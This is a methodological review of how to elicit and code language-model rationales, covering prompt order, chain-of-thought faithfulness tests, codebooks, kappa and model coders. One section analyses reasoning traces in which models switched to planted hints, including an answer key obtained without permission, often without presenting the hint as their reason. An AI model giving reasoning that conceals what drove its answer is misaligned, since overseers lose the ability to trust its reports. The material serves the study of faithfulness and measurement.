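Cai and colleagues fixed their keyword dictionary in advance. Four of its 11 categories concerned things the project might affect: property values, taxes or public spending, the supply or affordability of housing, and the quality of the neighbourhood. The others were distance, renting or owning, self-interest, social welfare, political identity, fairness and uncertainty. An explanation could fall into several categories.

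Explanations written before the choice mentioned distance more often than those written after it, by 32 percentage points for Qwen, 34 for Phi-4 and 14 for Gemma. When explaining first, Qwen also mentioned affordability 15 points less often and neighbourhoods 14 points more often, while Phi-4 mentioned uncertainty 27 points more often. The dictionary was the same throughout, so the differences come from the texts. The paper states that these frequencies "describe elicited text; they do not measure internal reasoning."

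Writing the reason first may have increased mentions of distance because a model that has not yet chosen begins by restating the situation, including how far away the project is. A model that has already chosen has to justify its choice instead. The rise in mentions therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the models gave distance more weight. The results for the three models also don't suggest a simple link between mentions and choices. Phi-4 had the largest rise in mentions of distance and the smallest excess disagreement, while Gemma had the smallest rise and by far the largest excess. Three models are too few to rule out a link, and Cai and colleagues did not test whether the content of the explanations accounted for the choices.

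Reasons can also change while verdicts stay the same. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 100 moral scenarios with their reasoning modes on and off. The models agreed with one another about equally well in both modes. In every model, reasoning changed the ethical framework the model named for its judgement more often than it changed the yes-or-no verdict. This may be partly because the framework label has more than two possible values, so it has more ways to change.

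### Gambles and scores

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) is a study of risky choices, motivated partly by the finding that putting reasons into words can change people's preferences. The researchers had 20 models choose between pairs of gambles, such as an 80% chance of 5,000 (option A) and 3,500 for certain (option B). Option A pays 0.8 × 5,000 = 4,000 on average, so an agent that cares only about the expected payoff would choose it. The prompt asked for the letter only, the letter "plus one brief sentence for explanation", or the letter plus a brief mathematical explanation. The researchers repeated each question ten times and correlated the models' choices with those of the payoff-maximising agent.

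For most models, asking for a one-sentence explanation brought the choices closer to the agent's. Asking for a mathematical explanation often moved them away again, which is surprising because the task consists of arithmetic. Ge and colleagues suggest that in models without training in mathematical reasoning, the request may add words without improving the decision. Both kinds of explanation made Claude Haiku 4.5's choices less like the agent's. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 hardly changed, probably because they work through a problem before answering whether or not the prompt asks for an explanation.

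The prompts didn't specify whether the letter or the explanation should come first, and Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of the two orders. Their results show that asking for an explanation affects the answer, but not whether the text of the explanation causes the effect. They also used only three basic pairs of gambles.

An older experiment more closely resembles the foundation's scoring. In *LLM as a Scorer* (2024), a version of GPT-4 from 2023 rated 25 sets of dialogues. Its average score was 5.34 when the prompt asked for the reasons before the score and 3.26 when it asked for the score first, although the reasons were similar. A coder would therefore have given much the same codes to reasons whose scores differed by about two points. Here the scores rose when the reasons came first, whereas Gemma's support for housing fell, so no standard adjustment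 can correct for the format.

Asking for a reason does not always improve the rating, either. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that gave an explanation before their verdict with judges that gave only a verdict. Removing the explanation generally made judgements less consistent on an easier set of comparisons. On a harder set, weaker models often did much worse without it, but a few of the strongest stayed stable or improved slightly.

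### Editing the reasoning to see whether the answer follows

If a rationale contributes to a rating, changing the rationale should sometimes change the rating. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested step-by-step reasoning in this way, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The researchers cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer, or inserted a mistake and let the model continue from there. In one problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The model had correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%.

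The answers depended on the reasoning much more in some tasks than in others. On three sets of school science questions, the reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time. On algebra problems, it did so more than 60% of the time. Without any reasoning, the model answered 96% of the easiest science questions correctly but only 28% of the algebra problems, so it needed the reasoning much more in algebra. Reasoning can therefore have little effect on an answer even when it comes first.

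Researchers still use these tests, with refinements. Lanham and colleagues also replaced the reasoning with rows of dots. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses a single "..." because later work found that repeated filler gave less reliable measurements. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step and deletes all the later ones, so the model can't correct the error in a later step before it answers.

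*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) includes the experiment closest to rating with stated criteria. In one of its four tasks, a model grades a chemistry answer by marking six to eight rubric entries true or false, then gives a score that should equal the total points for the true entries. The researchers changed some of the entries and asked for the score again. In another task, the model traces a short program step by step and states its output, and the researchers changed a value in the trace. In both tasks, a fixed rule links the intermediate text to the answer, so every edit has exactly one correct result. The table shows how often the three largest models' answers matched what the text implied.

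| Model | Rubric as written by the model | Rubric after editing | Program trace as written by the model | Program trace after editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 85% | 86% | 66% | 27% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 77% | 60% | 47% |
| Qwen3 235B | 83% | 83% | 74% | 17% |

Somov and colleagues conclude that such intermediate text influences models' answers but is not a reliable basis for them. The evidence is strong for program traces. The models could work out the output from the program itself, and after a trace was edited, they often did not give the output it implied. For rubrics, the conclusion fits the smaller models better. The paper's main measure counts a case as faithful only if the answer matches the text both before and after the edit, so a model that sometimes adds up points wrongly will score lower on this measure than on either match alone. This can happen even if the model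 follows edited rubrics as well as its own, as the three largest models did. Most of the fragility disappeared when a software tool did the adding.

Most ratings have no such rule. If the foundation changed "the plan is realistic" to "the plan is unrealistic" in a rationale, it would expect a lower score but couldn't say how much lower.

It is also uncertain how well editing the text reveals what the model would otherwise have done. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, compared text edits with activation patching, which replaces a network's internal values at a given point with values from another run. The small model Qwen3-4B had to follow a chain of invented facts and write down each step. When the researchers changed a written step, the model gave the answer implied by the new step in 88.2% of cases, compared with 76.9% when they left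 the text alone and patched the values at that step. They argue that text edits overstate how much the answer depends on the reasoning, since the model may simply be rereading the edited text. But patching the original fact in the prompt changed the answer only 83% of the time, so some of the gap may come from the limits of patching.

Edits can also understate a reason's effect. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, found that inserted text had small and unstable effects on models' decisions. Their alternative is to have the model continue from the same point many times and select the continuations with the desired property. The foundation could have its model write 50 rationales for one proposal, then compare the scores that follow rationales calling the plan realistic with the scores that follow the others. Because the model would write every sentence itself, the comparison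 would not depend on inserted text that it might never have written.

When the rating comes first, the corresponding test is to change the rating. In *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a model sees a false record saying that it answered a moral dilemma in a way it seldom does, and has to justify that answer. The foundation could tell its model that it had given a 4 to a proposal it usually gives an 8. If the model then fluently defended the 4, its rationales would be following the rating it was shown, regardless of where that rating came from.

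### Choosing a format

A rationale written before the rating is more likely to be part of how the model reached it, and the foundation can test this by editing or resampling the text. But asking for the rationale first can also change the ratings. If the foundation's model had behaved like Gemma in the housing survey, about a third of its ratings would have been different, and the rationales would have applied to those new ratings. Asking for the rating first may leave the ratings almost unchanged, as it did for Qwen and Gemma, but then the rationale cannot have produced them. Neither format shows why the model gave the ratings it did when it wasn't asked for reasons.

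The foundation should therefore choose a format before it rates anything and take the ratings and rationales from the same runs. To measure the format's effect, it could rate the same proposals twice with the number alone, once with the rating before the rationale, and once with the rationale first. Suppose 10% of the ratings differ between the two number-only runs, and that 14% in the rating-first run and 40% in the rationale-first run differ from the first number-only run. Of the 40 points of disagreement in the rationale-first run, about 10 would then be due to chance, roughly four to the request for a reason, and about 26 to writing the reason first. If the foundation has already made its awards from number-only ratings, it will learn more about the criteria behind those ratings by running the original prompt on edited proposals than by collecting rationales in a new format.

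## Coding rationales with a fixed codebook

Once the grant foundation has its 1,000 rationales, a coder has to turn them into counts. Social scientists call this work content analysis, and *Three Approaches to Qualitative Content Analysis* (Hsieh and Shannon, 2005) describes three kinds. In conventional content analysis, researchers draw the categories from the texts. In directed content analysis, they take the categories from a theory or earlier research and look for them in the texts. In summative content analysis, they count words or phrases and then interpret their use in the texts.

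Hsieh and Shannon illustrate the difference with research on dying patients. A researcher who knows little about how hospice patients feel would interview them and draw the categories from the transcripts. A researcher who wants to test the theory that people pass through denial, anger, bargaining, depression and acceptance would define these five stages first and then code the interviews for them.

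Researchers also call the two approaches inductive and deductive, the terms used in *The qualitative content analysis process* (2008). Deductive coding suits the foundation, which already has a list of criteria and wants to know how often each one appears in the rationales.

### What fixing the categories prevents, and what it costs

A researcher who chooses categories after seeing the results can produce almost any ranking of reasons. In the foundation's table, feasibility leads with 62% and novelty follows with 40%. Someone at the foundation who wanted to report that the model rewards new ideas could split feasibility into schedule (25%), team (22%) and methods (20%), and novelty would then lead by 15 points. Each of these categories is reasonable, and the rationales are the same as before. If the foundation fixes its codebook before anyone counts, nobody can choose the categories based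 on the results.

In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a text on measuring agreement in a program for coding documents, Krippendorff says that the lead researcher should write the coding instructions without reference to the texts that the coders will work on. He also says that the researcher should ignore any categories the coders add, except as suggestions for a later round. Hsieh and Shannon are more permissive. In their directed approach, a passage that fits none of the prepared categories gets a new code, or the researcher sets it aside and decides later whether it needs one.

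The stricter rule protects the count but can hide reasons that the texts contain. If the model often writes "the proposal is clearly written", none of the foundation's four codes applies. A coder will then either leave the rationale uncoded, which loses the reason, or code it as feasibility because clear writing suggests a competent team. Hsieh and Shannon note that researchers who start from a theory approach their texts with a strong bias, so a coder who expects rationales to mention feasibility will tend to read it into them.

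The codebook therefore needs an "other" code, and the foundation should publish how often coders used it. If 3% of the rationales contain a reason coded as "other", the four codes cover nearly all the reasons given. If 35% do, someone should read those rationales to find out which reasons the table leaves out.

A practical compromise is to develop the codebook on some of the rationales and apply it to the rest. The foundation could draw 20 of its 200 proposals at random, read their 100 rationales, add a code for clear writing if needed, freeze the codebook, and then code the other 900. It should split the rationales by proposal because the five rationales for a proposal are likely to resemble one another. If some of them were in the development set and others in the final count, the codebook would seem to fit new texts better than it does.

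### Decisions the codebook has to settle

A list of four words needs specific coding instructions before it can serve as a codebook. Without them, two careful people who both look for "budget" can produce quite different counts.

Code counts depend on how much text receives each set of codes. If coders mark every sentence separately, three sentences about feasibility add three to the count, and a wordy model seems to give every consideration more weight. For the foundation, it makes sense to code each rationale as a whole and mark each code at most once.

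The foundation also has to decide whether a rationale can receive several codes. Allowing only one makes the shares add up to 100%, but it forces the coder to guess which reason was the main one. Krippendorff requires the codes within a dimension to be mutually exclusive and to cover every case. The foundation can meet this requirement and still record several reasons by treating each criterion as its own dimension, with the values "for", "against" and "not cited". Praise for a realistic plan and complaints about an unrealistic one are then no longer counted together in the 62%.

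The hardest decision is what counts as citing a reason. A rationale can mention the budget as a plain fact, present it as a point in the proposal's favour, or describe it as having been ignored. A reason may also be implied. "One would expect no less from this applicant" might refer to the university, the team's earlier work or neither. Under a strict codebook, coders count only stated reasons. If a looser codebook lets them include inferred reasons, they find more, but the count then depends on their interpretation. The foundation could record implied reasons under a separate mark and report both totals.

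The table shows how a strict codebook would handle some invented rationales.

| Rationale | Codes |
|---|---|
| "The method is new, but one year is too short for the fieldwork." | Novelty: for. Feasibility: against |
| "The $90,000 budget covers two seasons of fieldwork." | Budget: mentioned, not used as a reason |
| "The score does not reflect the applicant's university." | Institution: mentioned, not used as a reason |
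| "One would expect no less from this applicant." | Institution: implied |
| "The proposal is clearly written." | Other: for |
| "This is an excellent proposal." | No reason given |

Coders should not see the ratings, because they will tend to assign directions that fit them, and the codes will then appear to explain the ratings. For example, "an ambitious plan" reads as praise next to a 9 and as a warning next to a 3. Rationales often reveal the rating, so someone should delete phrases such as "earns an 8" before coding. If the foundation compares models or prompts, coders also shouldn't know which one produced a text.

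### A worked codebook: reasons for buying sunscreen

Pandey and Jajoo (2026), in *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators*, built a codebook of this kind for reasons people gave. They showed 94 Indian women descriptions of three sunscreens: a herbal one for 499 rupees, a dermatologist's for 699 and a Korean one for 1,299. Each woman rated how likely she was to buy each product, from 1 to 5, and then wrote why. This produced 282 ratings with rationales.

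The codebook has seven families of reasons. Each receives +1 if the respondent gives it as a reason to buy, −1 if she gives it as a reason not to, and 0 if she doesn't use it.

| Family | +1 | −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Price and value | Worth the price | Too expensive or poor value |
| Trust in proof | Believes the claims | Doubts the claims |
| Natural ingredients | Natural or traditional appeal helps | It reduces trust |
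| Premium or Korean appeal | Attractive | Excessive or irrelevant |
| Local fit | Suits Indian skin and climate | Lacks local fit |
| Feel and routine | Texture or invisible finish helps | Doesn't suit daily use |
| Safety | Reassured | Worried about safety or regulation |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini coded all the rationales using the codebook, and the larger GPT-5.5 recoded those most likely to contain mistakes, such as rationales with no codes or unusually many. Neither model received the woman's ratings, her ranking of the products or her final choice. They could use the product description to interpret a word, but could not code a feature as a reason just because the product had it. For example, the Korean sunscreen's advertising emphasizes its origin, but the Korean code applies only if the respondent gives the origin as a reason.

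Pandey and Jajoo also removed labels that restate the outcome, such as an explicit intention to buy or a general liking for the product. "I would definitely buy this" predicts a high rating very well but gives no reason for it. In the foundation's codebook, "this is an excellent proposal" has the same problem.

Pandey and Jajoo drew the categories from the same 282 rationales they later coded, so the categories are not fully deductive. They did not use the purchase ratings to draw them, which kept them from picking categories that happened to predict the ratings. The seven families may still fit these women's answers better than another group's.

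To find out whether the coded reasons carried information, the researchers fitted a regression that predicted each purchase rating from facts about the respondent, her sunscreen habits and the product. They tested it on women whose answers they had not used to fit it. Its predictions were off by 0.863 points on average. Adding the seven reason codes reduced the average error to 0.625.

The researchers then tested whether a language model could supply the reasons instead. Gemma 4 31B wrote survey answers as respondents with similar backgrounds, and the researchers coded these answers and used the codes in the same regression. In a second version, the model wrote sceptical, balanced and enthusiastic answers for each case and could draw on the woman's real answers about the other two products. The table compares the errors with those from two controls.

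| Reasons given to the regression | Average error (points) |
|---|---|
| The respondents' own | 0.625 |
| None, with every code set to 0 | 0.918 |
| The respondents' own, shuffled among the 282 cases | 1.001 |
| Simulated, one kind of answer | 1.140 |
| Simulated, three kinds of answer combined | 1.013 |

Shuffling keeps the overall frequency of every code the same but attaches the reasons to the wrong cases. The simulated reasons were no more useful than the shuffled ones, and both did worse than no reasons. The model often repeated the selling points in the product description. One woman doubted that plant-based ingredients could protect her skin, which counts as a negative for both proof and natural ingredients. A simulated answer might instead list natural ingredients and local fit as attractions, because the description presents them that way.

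The shuffled control also matters for the foundation because a frequency table would be the same before and after the shuffle, even though only the unshuffled codes help predict anyone's rating.

The human reasons could help predict the ratings without having caused them. The women wrote their reasons after rating the product, so they could have chosen reasons to suit a rating that came from something else. In an additional check, Pandey and Jajoo replaced the seven codes with a count of positive and negative points in each rationale. The average error was 0.593, slightly lower than with the full codebook. Most of the predictive information therefore seems to lie in whether a woman wrote favourably about the product, and the study gives little evidence that distinguishing price from safety or texture improves the prediction. Pandey and Jajoo do not claim that the coded reasons caused the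 ratings.

### Three classifiers and the same 10,276 traces

A codebook with a single yes-or-no code, such as whether a text acknowledges a planted cue, can still give very different counts depending on how it is applied. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) compared three ways of applying that code to the 10,276 reasoning traces from *Lie to Me* in which a model had switched to the hinted answer.

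The simplest method was a set of 38 keyword patterns that matched phrases such as "the professor suggested". The second, which Young calls the pipeline, applied the same patterns first and passed every trace they didn't match to three language models, whose majority vote decided the result. The third was a single model, Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer. The acknowledgement rates were 74.4% for the keywords, 82.6% for the pipeline and 69.7% for Sonnet.

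The choice of classifier also changed which models appeared to acknowledge the hints most often. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the pipeline (98.9%) but seventh under Sonnet (68.3%). OLMo-3.1-32B rose from ninth under the pipeline (71.9%) to third under Sonnet (81.0%). DeepSeek-R1 reached 94.8% under the pipeline, 20 percentage points more than under Sonnet. The two rankings correlated at 0.67.

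The keyword patterns and Sonnet are less than five points apart overall, but they differ much more on some individual models. For Qwen3.5-27B the keywords gave 97.5% and Sonnet 68.3%, while for OLMo-3.1-32B they gave 66.5% and 81.0%. The errors and disagreements partly cancel in the total. The paper's keyword results are also inconsistent, since the rates it lists for the separate hints average about 82%, not 74.4%. The comparison between the pipeline and Sonnet doesn't have this problem.

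### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually report how well two coders agree. The simplest measure is the share of texts to which both give the same code, but two coders who work at random will also agree some of the time. If both mark 90% of texts "yes" without reading them, they will agree on about 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

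Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each coder kept their actual share of "yes" codes but assigned them independently of the other coder. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The widest gap in Young's data came from the hint that cited a Stanford professor. These are the counts for its 2,034 traces.

| | Sonnet: acknowledged | Sonnet: not acknowledged | Total |
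|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline: acknowledged | 1,095 | 883 | 1,978 |
| Pipeline: not acknowledged | 2 | 54 | 56 |
| Total | 1,097 | 937 | 2,034 |

The pipeline and Sonnet agreed on 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 traces, so

pₒ = 1,149 / 2,034 ≈ 0.565

The pipeline coded 97.2% of the traces as acknowledging the hint and Sonnet 53.9%. By chance, they would both say "yes" in 0.972 × 0.539 of cases and both say "no" in 0.028 × 0.461, so

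pₑ ≈ 0.524 + 0.013 = 0.537

κ ≈ (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) ≈ 0.06

A common scale calls any kappa below 0.20 slight agreement, but the highest kappa possible here was about 0.064, given how often each classifier accepted traces. Sonnet accepted only two traces that the pipeline had rejected, far fewer than the 30 or so expected by chance, so nearly all the disagreement comes from Sonnet applying a stricter standard.

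Young read some of the disputed traces to see what that standard was. In a typical one, the text mentions that the professor suggested B, then gives an analysis of the chemistry that also arrives at B. The keyword patterns match the reference to the professor and count the trace as an acknowledgement. Sonnet treats the analysis as the model's stated reason and the professor's suggestion as incidental. The pipeline therefore measures whether the text refers to the hint, while Sonnet measures whether the text presents the hint as a reason for the answer.

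Young considers both readings defensible, but Sonnet's seems better for judging faithfulness. If the professor's suggestion caused the model to switch to B, a trace that presents B as an independent conclusion is wrong about the cause, even though it mentions the suggestion. A mention is enough for someone who only wants to find prompts that contain a suspicious hint.

The gap was much smaller for some of the other hints.

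| Hint | Traces | Pipeline | Sonnet | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's suggestion | 2,034 | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.06 |
| The model's supposed earlier answer | 650 | 68.6% | 35.5% | 0.11 |
| Answer in the question's metadata | 1,531 | 60.4% | 69.9% | 0.36 |
| Answer linked to the grader | 2,829 | 80.6% | 77.7% | 0.42 |
| Answer key accessed without permission | 3,232 | 88.4% | 79.4% | 0.35 |

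Sonnet gave a higher rate only for the metadata hint. Young gives the example of a trace in which the model chooses D because it fits the "expected format". No keyword pattern matches this phrase, but Sonnet took it as an indirect reference to the metadata. This is another form of the foundation's problem with explicit and implied reasons. The higher rate may also have a technical cause, because the pipeline's panel saw only 4,000 characters of each trace and could have missed a reference outside that passage.

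The paper has no human codes, so it can't show which classifier was right more often. It also doesn't show how many of the 883 disputed traces follow the pattern in the example. Young recommends that researchers publish the classifier's full prompt, apply at least two classifiers and report the range of results. Coding all 10,276 traces with Sonnet cost $48.99, so expense is rarely a good reason to skip a second classifier.

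However, "between 70% and 83%" sounds like uncertainty about a single quantity, when the coding covers two different things. A trace can mention a hint without presenting it as a reason. The foundation would learn more by coding mention and use separately and reporting both rates.

When a code is rare, kappa can be low even though coders agree on nearly every rationale. Suppose two coders each mark the applicant's institution in 10 of the 1,000 rationales, but only five rationales are marked by both. They agree on 99% of the rationales, yet kappa is only 0.49, because coders who mark so few would agree on 98% by chance. *Same question, different history* (2026) studies whom models credit in disputes between nations. Its two model coders agreed on 97.0% of answers about whether a claimant had been erased, with a kappa of 0.60. The paper attributes the modest kappa to the rarity of erasure.

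The 99% means that the overall count is unlikely to be far off, but the 0.49 means that any particular rationale marked "institution" may have been miscoded. If neither coder ever marks a code, kappa can't be calculated because the formula becomes 0/0. This is the case for the foundation's 0% for the applicant's institution.

### Why agreement is not enough

Reliability is agreement between coders or between repeated codings of the same text. Validity is whether a code measures what the researcher claims it measures. Krippendorff distinguishes three checks of reliability. Stability means that a coder assigns the same codes when recoding the same texts. Replicability means that different people working independently from the same written instructions assign the same codes. Accuracy means that the codes match a trusted standard. Since researchers rarely have such a standard, Krippendorff recommends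 replicability as the usual measure of reliability.

A coding rule can be perfectly reliable and still wrong. A program that looks for the word "budget" will give the same codes every time, with a kappa of 1 between any two runs, but it will wrongly count "the $90,000 budget covers two seasons" as a reason. Similarly, if the instructions place every remark about the team under feasibility, two human coders will agree that "a distinguished group" belongs there, even if most readers would take it as a remark about prestige.

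The way researchers organise the coding can also inflate agreement. Krippendorff warns against choosing coders who know one another well or have a stake in the result, giving them undocumented training, and letting them settle doubtful cases by discussion. Such coders may agree because they share understandings that aren't in the written instructions. Another team with the same codebook would then get different counts.

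Low reliability is an obstacle to validity. If two coders can't agree on which rationales cite novelty, readers can't tell what a figure like "40% cite novelty" means. Researchers therefore need good agreement on each code before they interpret its count, because high average agreement across codes can hide one that nobody applies consistently.

A code can be valid as a description of what a rationale says without being valid as an explanation of the score. If a rationale credits a realistic plan, "feasibility: for" is the correct code, and people can check this by reading the sentence. The code is still correct if the university's name produced the score, because it records only what the model wrote.

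### When the coders are models

Language models now do much of this coding, because they can process thousands of texts cheaply and apply the same instructions to each. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, treat the models as measuring instruments that researchers have to test. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) adds that a model coder is a particular combination of model version, prompt and sampling settings. If the foundation changes any of these halfway through, a different coder will code the remaining texts.

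*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest agreement figures. Participants chose between AI advisors, and 95 of them explained their preference. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a codebook of 14 codes from these explanations. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.5 then each applied it independently, without access to which advisor the participant had chosen. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two coders, was 0.96 over all decisions. It was at least 0.93 for every code except general quality, where it was 0.67.

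These figures are evidence of reliability only. One of the coders had written the codebook after reading the same 95 explanations, and Anthropic developed two of the three. The account of the coding compares the models with one another but not with human coders. The three models may have interpreted the explanations correctly, or they may have shared an interpretation that people would not recognise. The weak result for general quality is plausible, since a vague category is hard for anyone to apply consistently.

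Models can share habits because developers train them on overlapping text and in similar ways. Two coders with the same habit will make the same mistake, and kappa will count it as agreement. *The human-authorship halo* (2025), which coded the reasons given for preferring one literary text to another, used coders from different model families to reduce this risk. Its three model coders agreed with one another more than its human coders did on the categories that needed the most interpretation. Kappa was 0.48 for the models and 0.34 for the humans on voice and naturalness, and 0.47 and 0.27 on novelty. The agreement figures don't show whether the models followed the codebook more consistently or resolved its ambiguities in the same way by habit.

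Disagreement among models is easier to interpret. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models with subject experts, crowd workers and the paper's own authors. On texts that the models coded alike, the experts agreed with one another 93% of the time. On texts that divided the models, the experts agreed substantially less often. Disagreement between models can therefore point to texts that are hard for people too, and the foundation could use it to decide which rationales its staff should read. The result also gives some reassurance about agreement between models, which often occurs on texts that experts find clear.

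The remaining errors may still matter if they mostly go in one direction. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) describes model coders that look competent on average but shift the estimate of how common a category is. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* describes a related problem, in which the errors depend on something the researcher wants to study. In one set of coded interviews, the errors varied with the interviewees' characteristics. If the foundation's coder could see the applicants' names, it might read "ambitious" as praise for a famous university and as criticism of an obscure college. The foundation would then mistake the coder's bias for a difference between the rationales.

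Researchers look for such errors by comparing the model's codes with human ones. Fang and colleagues recommend that people code a subset of the texts that includes enough examples of each category and is not used to write or refine the model's prompt. The researchers should also decide beforehand how much agreement their purpose requires. If trained people agree only moderately, researchers shouldn't expect near-perfect agreement from a model. Once the foundation knows how often its coder errs, it can correct the counts.

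Human codes can be wrong. *AltRA-Test* (2026), which proposes a statistical test for replacing human coders with models, points out that a model that repeats people's errors will agree with them. For example, the foundation's staff and its coder might both misread "a distinguished group" as a remark about feasibility. Every test that uses human codes as its reference has this limitation.

A random sample also can't test a code that rarely occurs. To check the 0% for the applicant's institution, the foundation's staff could write 50 rationales that cite the university, some openly and some by implication, and mix them in with the real ones. If the coder finds 48 of the 50, the 0% is probably a fair description of what the model wrote. If it finds only 20, the real rationales may contain references that the coder missed.

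## What studies that coded model rationales found

Researchers have drawn very different conclusions from coded rationales. Cai and colleagues drew only modest conclusions from their keyword counts. Others have used codes to explain models' mistakes, check whether scores match their justifications, measure the effect of a label, or argue that people and models judge by similar criteria. How well the codes support such conclusions depends mainly on what the researchers varied and compared.

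### Reasons for calling a photograph real

Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026), in *Can You Trust What You See?*, tested whether people and models can tell genuine photographs from generated ones. They collected 200 genuine photographs of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as pictures of dented cars, spoiled food and receipts. Six image generators each produced a counterpart to every photograph. Four models judged all 1,400 images, and 136 people judged 20 images each, half of them genuine.

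People and models both answered "real", "synthetic" or "unsure" and chose one to three reasons from a list of ten, such as inconsistent shadows or "looks like a real photo". The models also had to write an explanation of one or two sentences. This was optional for people, who wrote one in 1,574 of 2,720 trials (57.9%).

Claude Sonnet 4.6 coded these texts and 5,599 explanations from the models. The codebook consisted of the ten listed reasons and three codes that Tan and colleagues added after reading a pilot sample of 200 texts. One added code, the "no-anomaly default template", covers statements that an image shows no signs of AI but that include no concrete observation about the image. The table shows how often raters used this template when they judged an image to be real. Balanced accuracy is the average of a rater's accuracy on genuine images and on generated images.

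| Rater | "Real" explanations using the template | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 79% | 66.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45% | 76.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45% | 78.9% |
| People | 14% | 64.8% |

People also appealed to intuition in about a fifth of their texts and to everyday experience in another fifth. Both appeals were almost absent from the models' texts. One participant judged a picture of burnt toast beside fresh tomatoes not to be real because nobody would serve them together. All four models classified it as real, and GPT-5.1 cited its natural textures and lighting.

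Tan and colleagues conclude that the coding "gives a concrete cause" for their main results. No model called a genuine photograph synthetic, but all missed many generated ones, and they connect this caution with the template. They also attribute the low overlap between human and model errors to the different kinds of reasons people and models gave.

The missing human texts weaken the comparison. A person who had ticked "looks like a real photo" had little reason to write it out again, whereas a model had to write something every time. The human texts may therefore come disproportionately from trials in which the person noticed something specific. The results for receipts are consistent with this. People wrongly rejected 61 of 119 genuine receipts, and the paper analyses 46 written reasons for these rejections, a response rate of 75% compared with 57.9% overall. However, receipts may just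 have prompted more comments.

A rough calculation shows how much the gap could matter. If people wrote a reason for 57.9% of their "real" verdicts, and 14% of those reasons used the template, then the template accompanied about 8% of all their "real" verdicts. Another 42% had no written reason. If every verdict had required one, the share using the template could have been anywhere from 8%, if none of the added reasons used it, to 50%, if all of them did. GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-VL-235B exceed the upper limit, but the two Gemini models fall within the range. The difference in appeals to intuition remains under the same calculation, because the lowest possible figure for people is about 12%, compared with under 1% for the models. But the prompt told the models that they were experts at analysing images, which gave them little encouragement to write that a picture feels wrong.

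The ticked reasons are a better basis for comparison. Everyone had to choose at least one, and the list included "Intuitive, hard to explain", so a comparison of those choices would have no missing answers.

The codes also don't establish what caused the errors. No feature of a photograph proves that it is genuine, so "no visible AI artifacts" may be an accurate reason for calling it real. If a model calls an image synthetic only when it detects an obvious flaw, the template describes that rule quite well. Across the four models, greater use of the template goes with lower accuracy, but this is only a difference between two weaker models and two stronger ones. People used the template least and had the lowest balanced accuracy.

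To test whether everyday plausibility affects the verdicts, researchers could generate sensible and absurd scenes of equal visual quality and see whether people reject the absurd ones more often than models do. They should also use a second coder. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their single coder may miss the same things as the models whose explanations it coded.

### Justifications that fit their scores

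Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, used codes to check whether models' scores agreed with their justifications. They studied how much generative AI could speed up different jobs. Nine models rated 44 work activities, such as writing long documents, in each of 25 groups of occupations, for a total of 1,100 combinations. For each combination, a model estimated three probabilities: that AI would save little time, that a language model alone would save at least a quarter of the time, and that saving that much would require additional software or image processing. The researchers combined these probabilities into an exposure score from 0 to 1.

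The models also wrote a one-sentence justification for each set of probabilities. The prompt asked for some analysis first, but the required output format put the justification after the probabilities, so the justification could not have influenced them.

DeepSeek V4 Flash, which was not one of the nine raters, coded 18,583 justifications with 14 fixed tags. Five tags mark affordances, or ways AI could help with the activity. Others mark explicit limitations, constraints that require a human, the need to integrate with other software, and features of the wording such as hedging. Henseke and colleagues report how the tags relate to the scores rather than how often each tag occurs. The table shows the estimated change in the score for each additional tag.

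| Additional tag | All justifications | Same activity and occupation |
|---|---|---|
| Affordance (average effect) | +0.084 | +0.040 |
| Human constraint | −0.064 | −0.019 |
| Explicit limitation | −0.106 | −0.056 |

The middle column partly reflects differences between activities. Carrying heavy objects, for example, is likely both to receive a low score and to prompt a remark about AI's limitations. The last column removes such differences by comparing only justifications for the same activity in the same occupation group. When two models rate the same activity for the same group, the one whose justification includes an additional limitation tends to give a score 0.056 lower, after adjusting for each model's usual scores, the length of the text and the other tags.

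A second coder, Gemini 2.5 Flash, recoded 10,989 justifications, and its tag decisions matched DeepSeek's 87.4% of the time on average. The relationship between affordances and scores varied widely between raters. Within the same activity and occupation, the coefficient was 0.089 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.004 for GPT-4o.

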